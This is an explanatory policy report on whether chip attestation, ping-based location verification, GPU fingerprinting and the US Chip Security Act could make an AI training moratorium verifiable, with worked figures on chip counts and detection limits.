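# On-chip governance and chip location verification: could they make an AI training moratorium enforceable?

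## The enforceability objection and what a verifier would have to show

A training moratorium is a rule that forbids AI training runs above a stated size or capability for a stated time. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of processors work through a large body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers. One long-standing doubt is whether anyone could tell if developers were complying with a moratorium. On-chip governance mechanisms are a proposed remedy. They are security features in a processor, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) or attached hardware that report on or restrict the processor's use.

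The best-known call for a moratorium is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published in March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", according to Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, and wanted governments to step in if the labs did not act quickly. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). The employees wanted tools that could verify a slowdown was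 happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

### The objection, premise by premise

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quotes a Twitter response to the 2023 letter from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning. Ng wrote that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" that would stop every team from scaling up its language models unless governments stepped in. His claim that voluntary restraint would fail is weaker than the claim that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He opposed a government-imposed one mostly on other grounds, and Fortune (2023) reported that he considered it anti-competitive and a terrible precedent. Urs Gasser went further, telling TUM (2023), his university in Munich, that enforcing such a moratorium worldwide would be impossible.

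The Brookings commentary has the fullest early version of the enforceability objection. It argues that the US government lacks the staff and the technical means to check compliance, so it would have to rely on companies to certify their own good behaviour. Without a whistleblower, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". The commentary contrasts uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, with data and computing power, which are easy to get and have endless lawful uses. It also argues that a US moratorium would have no force abroad.

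Anthropic, which says it would like the option of a pause, has stated the objection more recently. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," and adds that whoever carries on while others stop could inherit the lead. Anthropic also says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Because nobody can yet meet that condition, Anthropic can make this promise without having to act on it, so the promise is weak evidence of what it would do. But Anthropic carries out training runs itself, so it is well placed to judge how hard they are to find.

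The objection is that developers can hide training, so rivals will cheat or suspect each other of cheating, and a moratorium will bind only honest developers.

The first premise covers two kinds of hiding. A developer might run chips in a building that nobody else knows about, or train a new model in a known data centre while claiming that the chips there are answering customers' questions. Brookings' point about endless lawful uses is about the second kind. A verifier needs a complete count of chips to detect the first kind and a believable record of what the chips did to detect the second.

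The second premise depends on the chance of detection and on how large the penalty is relative to the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret run is worth G to the party that completes it, and that a party caught in time loses that gain and suffers a further penalty L. If the chance of being caught in time is d, cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − d)G is greater than dL, which means when d is less than G/(G + L). If the penalty is as large as the gain, the chance of detection has to reach one half before cheating stops being worthwhile. If the penalty is three times the gain, one quarter is enough. If it is only a tenth of the gain, the verifier has to catch about 91% of attempts. If the first developer to reach some level of AI gains a decisive advantage, as some people think, then G is enormous and even good detection may fail to deter cheating.

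Suspicion can do the same damage even if no one cheats. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, asks in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes. If he is right, an honest party has no way to reassure its rival. This is why Anthropic treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. Intelligence agencies might notice some violations by luck or by spying, but a party that wants the others to keep pausing must be able to show that it has stopped.

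The conclusion follows easily for a moratorium in one country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that US labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. No chip feature would remove that fear, because China would not have agreed to anything. For a moratorium that several countries have accepted, the conclusion needs both premises, and the first is partly an engineering question.

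### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether people are following a rule, and enforcement means making them follow it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. In the arithmetic above, verification raises d and enforcement raises L.

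Critics often conflate detecting violations with deterring them. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece from August 2026, objects to an AI treaty because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with five recognised nuclear states. It argues that American security guarantees did more than the treaty to stop the spread. That may well be right, but it is a complaint about incentives and penalties. The piece does not say that inspectors failed to notice the new arsenals, so better chips would do little to answer its objection.

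The verifier's task also depends on the rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes a complete halt on training from a cap. Under a halt, the verifier checks that chips do only inference (running finished models) and that the models are permitted. Under a cap, the verifier checks that no training run exceeds the limit. Lui considers the cap arguably more technically demanding to verify, though it allows useful training to continue.

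### Why chips are the proposed point of control

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the standard example. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

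Besides chips, training needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but a developer can easily copy data and algorithms and carry them across a border unseen. Chips are physical objects that have to be made and shipped, and they draw a lot of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes earlier research that describes computing power as detectable, excludable (governments can keep chips from particular buyers) and quantifiable. The supply chain also involves few firms. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates the manufacturing. He thinks a pause would be infeasible without control of that supply chain.

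Scher and Thiergart give several reasons to track chips rather than just look for secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to find. Improved methods of distributed training will let many separate sites act as one, so no single site need look suspicious. The chip supply chain is also narrow, so a verifier can start by counting chips as they leave the factory and then try to keep track of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) applies the same logic in a full draft treaty, which sets limits in FLOP and checks them by tracking AI chips and verifying their use.

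The supply chain may not stay narrow. Amir points out that within a year of tighter US controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. Making phone processors is a long way from making data-centre accelerators in quantity, but the example shows that a state under pressure will pay to build its own supply.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The link between a limit in FLOP and a number of chips is one line of arithmetic:

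chips × seconds = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, which gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so a developer who wants to finish in that time needs about 29,000 chips. A more patient developer needs fewer, as does one whose run is smaller:

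| Length of run | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 790 |

Brookings' claim that computing power is readily accessible is true of a few chips, but 29,000 data-centre accelerators are a large industrial purchase that somebody would probably notice. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year needs fewer than 800, and at that scale the claim begins to look right. The objection is therefore stronger if the moratorium forbids smaller runs, and better training methods keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given capability.

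The formula also shows that a verifier can tolerate very little undetected diversion at known sites. An operator with a million declared chips could supply the whole 10²⁶ FLOP run by diverting 2.9% of their time for 100 days. The chips would not have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart mention holdings of 5,000 chips as the kind that might be combined for a large run, and six such holdings would be enough.

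### The 2024 proposal

The phrase "on-chip governance" comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The institute's notice of publication, IAPS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, also presents the concept as new. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Aarne, Fist and Withers mainly had these export controls in mind, rather than a moratorium, and saw enforcing them as the promising first use. Checking international agreements on large-scale training would come later.

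They proposed two functions. The first is verification, in which a chip's user makes claims about its work that another party can check, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over the data or the model. The second is an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which the chip stops working or slows down. Because a regulator could refuse to renew a licence, licences could be used for enforcement as well as verification. Both functions would require a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating if its firmware was out of date or a required licence had lapsed. They estimated that leading firms could close the gaps in existing chips with 18 months to four years of work. They still expected to need some physical inspections and a way to track who owns the chips.

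### Keys, firmware and attestation

All of this depends on attestation, a statement about a device's identity or state that the device signs with a secret number called a private key. Only someone who holds that key can produce the signature, but anyone who has the matching public key can check it. In outline, the maker places a private key inside the chip during manufacture and certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. When the chip starts up, its root of trust, the protected part that holds the key, checks that the maker has signed the firmware and computes a short fingerprint of it that would change if anyone altered the code. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip sends back a signed message containing that number, the fingerprint and whatever else the verifier has asked for. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay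 an old answer.

A valid signature establishes only that something holding the private key signed the message after the challenge arrived. The verifier has to infer the rest, including that the key has never left the chip and that the firmware measures what its makers claim. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for location checks, because an operator who extracted it could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

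The basic technology is old and widespread. The CNAS report notes that it keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones, lets Google check that chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, and helps to catch cheats in multiplayer games. But manufacturers do not usually design commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Under a moratorium, the attacker could be a government with thousands of chips in its own buildings and years to work on them. Trust would also be harder to establish than under export controls, where the United States would be checking other people's use of American chips. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would have to believe the other's attestations, and China would be relying on a mechanism designed by an American company. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use,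 finds that the ones treaty verification needs most are also the least mature.

Some advocates of a slowdown think the technology is unnecessary. The AI Frontiers article proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading labs, with access to staff, work logs and code, and points out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. Scher and Thiergart agree that physical access can often substitute for technical tools. But physical access is far more intrusive, and inspectors in a lab would see trade secrets that a signed message from a chip need not reveal. The article's proposal also still relies on counting chips from manufacturers' records to rule out hidden projects.

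For a verifier who does want to rely on the chips, the work falls into five tasks, in this order:

1. **Locate the chips.** The verifier establishes where each declared chip is and checks that it stays there. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2025, concerns this task.
2. **Read their records.** A chip in a known building may still be training a forbidden model. The verifier needs an account of chip-time complete enough that the unexplained remainder could not add up to a forbidden run, which in the example means less than 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
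3. **Limit their use.** A licence that expires, or a restriction on how chips may connect to each other, could stop a violation or slow it down while governments decide what to do.
4. **Trust the mechanism.** The operator has physical possession of the chip and the maker knows its design. Either might be able to falsify what it reports.
5. **Cover the stock.** Chips without the mechanism, and undeclared chips whose existence or location the verifier has not been told, will answer no challenge at all. In the example, 29,000 of them are enough.

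## Checking where a chip is

A verifier can check the position of a declared chip without visiting it, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it cannot be in Shanghai. Ping-based location verification uses this limit. The verifier sends the chip a short message, called a ping, from landmark servers (ordinary servers at known places) and times the reply.

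The CNAS report suggested location verification for AI chips in January 2024, and Brass and Aarne developed the idea that April in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They wanted to detect chips smuggled into restricted countries. That is easier than enforcing a moratorium, mainly because it requires identifying only the country a chip is in, rather than the building.

### The procedure

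An unsigned design paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns their proposal into a working sequence. In outline:

1. When the maker issues the chip's keys, a registry records the public key beside the chip's owner and declared site.
2. Once the chip is installed and online, it contacts one landmark over an encrypted link. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the declared site.
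3. Each landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Most GPUs cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's main processor carries the messages. It must not be able to produce the signature on its own.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result.
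6. The landmarks convert their times into distances and work out where the chip could be.

The landmark does the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock. It keeps the shortest result because congestion can only delay a message.

### From time to distance

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms), which is two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

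distance ≤ 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A 2 ms round trip to a landmark in Singapore means the signal travelled for at most 1 ms each way, so the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. Shanghai is some 3,800 km away. A signal needs at least 19 ms each way to cover that distance, so a chip there cannot reply in under about 38 ms.

The 200 km circle also excludes Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, but it includes part of southern Malaysia and some Indonesian islands. With several landmarks, the verifier draws a circle around each and looks for the chip where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining these distances as a separate technical problem, because each estimate has its own error.

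The round trip includes the time the chip takes to sign. *AI compute governance: Verifying AI chip location*, a 2024 blog post, contains a guess that signing takes less than 1 ms, but a full millisecond would add 100 km to the circle's radius. A cautious verifier does not subtract the signing time, so the circle is larger than necessary but always contains the chip.

Real networks make the circles larger still. IAPS applied the formula to measured internet delays, using a hypothetical landmark in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data centre took 4.665 ms one way, which gives a limit of 933 km and rules out mainland China for practical purposes. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km and rules out very little. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka and Shanghai about 1,400 km, so the limits were two to four times the true distances. Internet traffic takes detours. In one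 example from the report, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km via Stockholm and Munich instead of 7,500 km.

If delays usually run at three times the physical minimum, a landmark's distance from the chip can be at most about a third of its distance from the nearest place it is meant to rule out.

### Why an operator can add delay but not remove it

An operator can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, which enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. But the operator cannot make a reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time one-sided evidence for this reason. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one shows almost nothing about where it is. Traffic can also be very slow when nobody is delaying it. IAPS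 found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

The rule therefore has to make the operator prove where a chip is. A chip that does not answer quickly enough fails the check, whatever the reason. This will cause false alarms when a network is congested or badly routed. The unsigned design paper would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted over hours or days. The 2024 blog post suggests timing an ordinary ping to the same address and subtracting that time from the signed ping's, so that congestion cancels out. But the operator may also control the answer to the ordinary ping, and could slow it down from the start.

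The guarantee also depends on using the physical limit. Many location systems instead use past measurements to estimate how far a signal usually travels in a given time, so they draw much smaller circles. The unsigned paper proposes a curve of this kind, set so that about 95% of observed cases fall below it. A signal on a private fibre line can travel farther in that time than the curve predicts, because it avoids the detours and queues built into the curve. IAPS does not expect a determined adversary to find this difficult.

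Signals can travel faster than 200 km per ms, since radio and laser links through air or space run at close to 300 km per ms. A verifier worried about such links can assume 300, which stretches the Singapore circle from 200 km to 300 km. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that chips fairly close to a landmark would often fail to prove it under this stricter rule, perhaps more than half the time.

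### Hong Kong and Shenzhen

The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are roughly 30 km apart, with a border between them. Light in fibre covers 30 km and back in 0.3 ms. To show that a chip is in Hong Kong, a landmark in the city centre would need to receive the chip's signed reply in less time than that, and the signing alone might take longer. A second landmark in Shenzhen would not help, because the operator could delay the chip's replies to it, making the chip seem farther away.

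Seoul has the same problem. The 2024 blog post puts the North Korean border 38 km from the city, so ruling out North Korea would require a reply within 0.38 ms. The typical round trip between two Microsoft cloud regions inside South Korea was 10 ms. That gives a radius of 1,000 km, which reaches into North Korea, China and Japan. For sites close to a border, the unsigned design paper suggests more landmarks or digitally signed satellite signals.

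This problem arises at only a few borders under export controls, but it would be the normal case under a moratorium, because the verifier needs to know whether a chip is still in its declared data centre. A developer who wants to hide 29,000 chips may only have to move them across town. A landmark inside the data centre, connected by a direct cable, might locate chips more precisely, since 0.01 ms of delay corresponds to 1 km. But signing would have to be very fast or take a very predictable amount of time, and the landmark would be on the operator's premises.

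An anti-smuggling system can keep its landmarks in friendly countries, because it only has to show that a chip is close to a landmark. A moratorium that covered China would need landmarks in Chinese cities, and IAPS warns that a government could take over landmarks within its reach and falsify their timings. China would have the same worry about landmarks in the United States.

### Field tests

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips that used Google cloud servers as landmarks. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call the H100 prototype a rudimentary version of the method.

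Alpay and Alpay published more detailed measurements in June 2026. They rented a server with a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and timed its connection to RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices worldwide. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one that reported a physically impossible time, presumably because its registered position was wrong. Timings from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which means the server was within 79 km of that device. The measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried.

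Results elsewhere were less precise. With 167 devices, the researchers placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest device was farther away. For a machine in Sofia, they had only 30 reference points, and the smallest circle bounding its location had a radius of 3,168 km. That test ruled out nine of 11 false locations but could not rule out Reykjavik.

These results support country-level checks where landmarks are dense, but they are weaker evidence that such checks could enforce a moratorium. The false locations listed for the Sofia test were mostly on other continents, so rejecting them is little evidence that the method would detect a move to the next town. The 79 km circle from the best test would cover both Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Nobody tried to manipulate the measurements, and for the B200, the devices timed replies from an open network port on the server,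 without a signature from the GPU.

Researchers have located ordinary computers with similar precision. The unsigned design paper cites work that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were very well placed.

### Making sure the right chip replied

All these limits apply to whatever device holds the private key, so a decoy with a stolen key could respond from beside the landmark while the real chip ran somewhere else.

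In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of by a key. These differences affect which part of a GPU finishes a task first. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter over many rounds and records the order in which they reach it. A number called the seed decides which threads race and how long each one waits. A new seed gives a new pattern, so the operator cannot reuse an old answer. The maker would run the program on every chip before sale, using many seeds, and store the patterns. Later, a landmark would send the chip an unused seed, time the answer and compare the pattern with the stored ones.

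The program was tested on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, or 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two checks raised accuracy to 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

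This result is promising, but the sample is small, and picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million. The interval for the paired check still allows an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 wrong answers each time the verifier checked a fleet of a million chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the patterns survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. Enrolment would take about 100 minutes per chip, because weekly checks for five years would use up 260 seeds and each seed needs eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

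The length of a run is a more serious problem for checking location. An operator who made the program just 1% faster would gain 29 ms, enough to move the chip 2,900 km away without the answer arriving late. To limit that distance to 200 km, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible run time to within 2 ms, less than 0.1% of the total. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might speed up the program, or hide extra distance in the normal variation between runs. In its present form, the fingerprint could help show which chip answered, but it would make the measurement of that chip's location unreliable.

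Alpay and Alpay also fingerprinted GPUs by measuring how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. They told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Tee and Happel's test is more informative about whether individual chips can be told apart, because all 24 of their chips were the same model.

### Satellites, inspectors and paperwork

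Satellite positioning is an alternative, and a GPS receiver with a clear view of the sky is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, according to IAPS. But the signals do not reliably reach the inside of a data centre, and ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature to show they are genuine. Researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast authenticated signals. The unsigned design paper proposes using these at sites near borders, though the owner would have to install antennas.

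Inspectors can identify a particular chip in a particular rack, which a ping cannot do. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive and expensive, and would reserve it for high-risk exports and cases where other checks have raised suspicion. Inspectors need to know which serial numbers to expect. They should also test that the equipment works, since US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had displayed dummy servers with copied labels. Video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake.

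Inspectors can detect a large removal of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose an operator with a million declared chips has moved 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, to a secret site. If inspectors choose *n* serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they will miss the removal with probability 0.971ⁿ, which is about 5% for 100 chips. They still have to travel to wherever those 100 chips are supposed to be, and the method works only for declared chips. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections, which concentrated on individual facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

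They also propose random return requests, in which the owner has to send a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones. In one study they cite, staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. A chip returned on time was probably in the right country, but the operator could have fetched it from a secret building in the same city, so the proposal suits export controls better than a moratorium.

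Company declarations are the cheapest method and the easiest to falsify. Avellar and Grunewald rate export document checks as low in effectiveness and useful mostly against people with little or moderate skill at evasion. The other methods still depend on declarations, because without a claimed location there is nothing for an inspector or a landmark to test.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Coverage |
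|---|---|---|---|
| Signed pings | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Every enrolled chip that is switched on and connected |
| Satellite positioning | Receivers and antennas at each site | 3–100 metres with a clear signal | Poor inside data centres |
| On-site inspection | High, mainly staff and travel | The individual rack | A sample of chips at declared sites |
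| Random return requests | Shipping, spare chips and trained staff | Usually the country | A sample of registered chips |
| Company declarations | Low | An exact address, if true | Every chip the company chooses to declare |

The ping costs come from Avellar and Grunewald. The yearly figure matches an estimate reported in Transformer of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. In 2024, IAPS expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Both sums are tiny compared with the price of the chips. But both estimates are for systems meant to catch smugglers, and a system for telling one building from another would need far more landmarks.

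Signed pings are the only method in the table that could check every enrolled chip every day, but they can't locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse. A chip may stop responding because it has failed, because its owner has sold it, or because it is running in a building with no outside connection. The design in the unsigned paper would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so the verifier could treat an unexplained silence as a reason to send an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this sort of combination, with continuous pings and visits when something looks wrong.

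### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Transformer mentions an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years, though they rated the method's feasibility as high. Ansari thinks software versions are possible in the near term, but that versions with strong resistance to tampering still need research. Nvidia already has a software version in use.

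Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free and open-source tool, in 2025 and has marketed it mainly as a way for customers to look after their own equipment. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the tool maps a customer's GPUs around the world, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. It estimates location from communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia both makes the chips and operates the landmarks, which are the servers at the other end of the delay measurements.

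On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia's release, *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, says customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

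Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the release gives no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered an earlier report that cloud providers in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Some companies seem willing to use the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would promise to do so if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

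Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that the software can run on a large scale, but not that it can catch cheating. Installing it was optional when Nvidia introduced it, and customers with something to hide had little reason to do so. The new rule changes that for one group of companies, but it leaves out American operators, whose chips a moratorium would have to cover. Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is about the distance from Hong Kong to Shenzhen.

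### What a true location leaves open

If every check works and each declared chip is where its owner says, the verifier can put an upper limit on how much computation a site's declared chips could have done. At the speed assumed earlier, a building with 5,000 chips can perform at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so it cannot complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in that time by itself, though it could contribute to a run shared by several sites. A building with 50,000 chips could complete the run in about two months.

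A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because a customer in another country can rent it over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access. Martin reports that the department wanted to stop companies from getting around restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

The signed reply also contains nothing about the chip's work, so a landmark would get the same answer during training as during inference. Scher and Thiergart think location checks would be unnecessary if controls on what chips compute were secure enough, because a verifier could then govern the chips remotely wherever they were.

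## What United States bills would require of chip makers

Nvidia chose to require some of its customers to use Fleet Intelligence, and it could drop that requirement. The Chip Security Act would make a check on where AI chips end up a legal condition of exporting them from the United States. Members of both parties have backed the bill since May 2025, and by early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The first version called for location verification on every exported AI chip, but the version its House sponsor put forward in June 2026 would let the government accept periodic counts of the chips instead.

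### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) (S. 1705) on May 8. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) (H.R. 3447), with three other Republicans and four Democrats. The House sponsors were responding to reports that smugglers were getting export-controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

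The Senate bill gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered product before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, but it must use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. A firmware update that lets a chip answer signed pings would probably qualify. The deadline roughly matches the most optimistic estimate for deploying such pings, IAPS's six months.

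The bill covers certain advanced chips and computers, identified by their codes on the existing export control list or by any similar codes that replace them.

The bill would also require anyone licensed to export these products to report promptly to the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learn of credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the location on the licence application, that it has a different user, or that someone has tried to tamper with it.

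The most relevant part for a moratorium is a study of stronger mechanisms, due within a year. It would have to cover ways to prevent tampering, verify a chip's workload (what it is computing) and change how illicitly acquired chips function. The Secretary would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Within two more years, the Secretary would have to require any methods that seemed appropriate.

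In return, exporters might get easier access to foreign markets. Under the bill, the Secretary would recommend where the government could relax export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms.

### What changed by June 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, 2025, is a proposed replacement for the whole text. (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute".) It extends the deadline to one year, and chips no longer have to be "outfitted with" a mechanism, only "secured by" one. The draft then lists mechanisms that count:

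- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary decides can establish location with significant confidence

Only the pings necessarily involve the chip. The draft also says the Act does not direct the Secretary to require hardware-based location verification, a kill switch, or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a permitted area). It seems to drop the studies of workload verification and of changing how smuggled chips function.

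The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Under its main provisions, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the mechanism now has to show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which is a narrower question than where the chip is.

In June 2026 Huizenga offered the Act again as an amendment to the House's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. The amendment is weaker than the March text in two places. The March text would have made the Secretary require verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the amendment limits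 that duty to what the Secretary's own recommendations call for, which are due 210 days after enactment. The March text also required the final rule to include a reporting duty, but the amendment makes this optional, providing that the rule "may include" one.

| | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported chips and computers under certain control codes | The same, but the Secretary may limit it to products marketed for AI data centres | Exported advanced AI chips | Exported products designed or marketed for data centres, excluding ordinary processors and network switches |
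| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism on the product that verifies location | Audits or inventories, company certifications, pings, others | Audits or inventories, company attestations, pings, others | As in March |
| Duty to report | On credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | The same | Whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | As in March, but optional |
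| Further studies | Within one year: tampering, workload verification, altering smuggled chips | Tampering; the other two apparently dropped | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years: tampering and any other method the Secretary chooses |
| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

One improvement in the March text is that a company must report when it fails to confirm a chip's location. Under the May 2025 bills, a company that never checked on its chips would have had nothing to report. The new rule is the right one for pings, because a slow reply doesn't prove whether a chip has moved.

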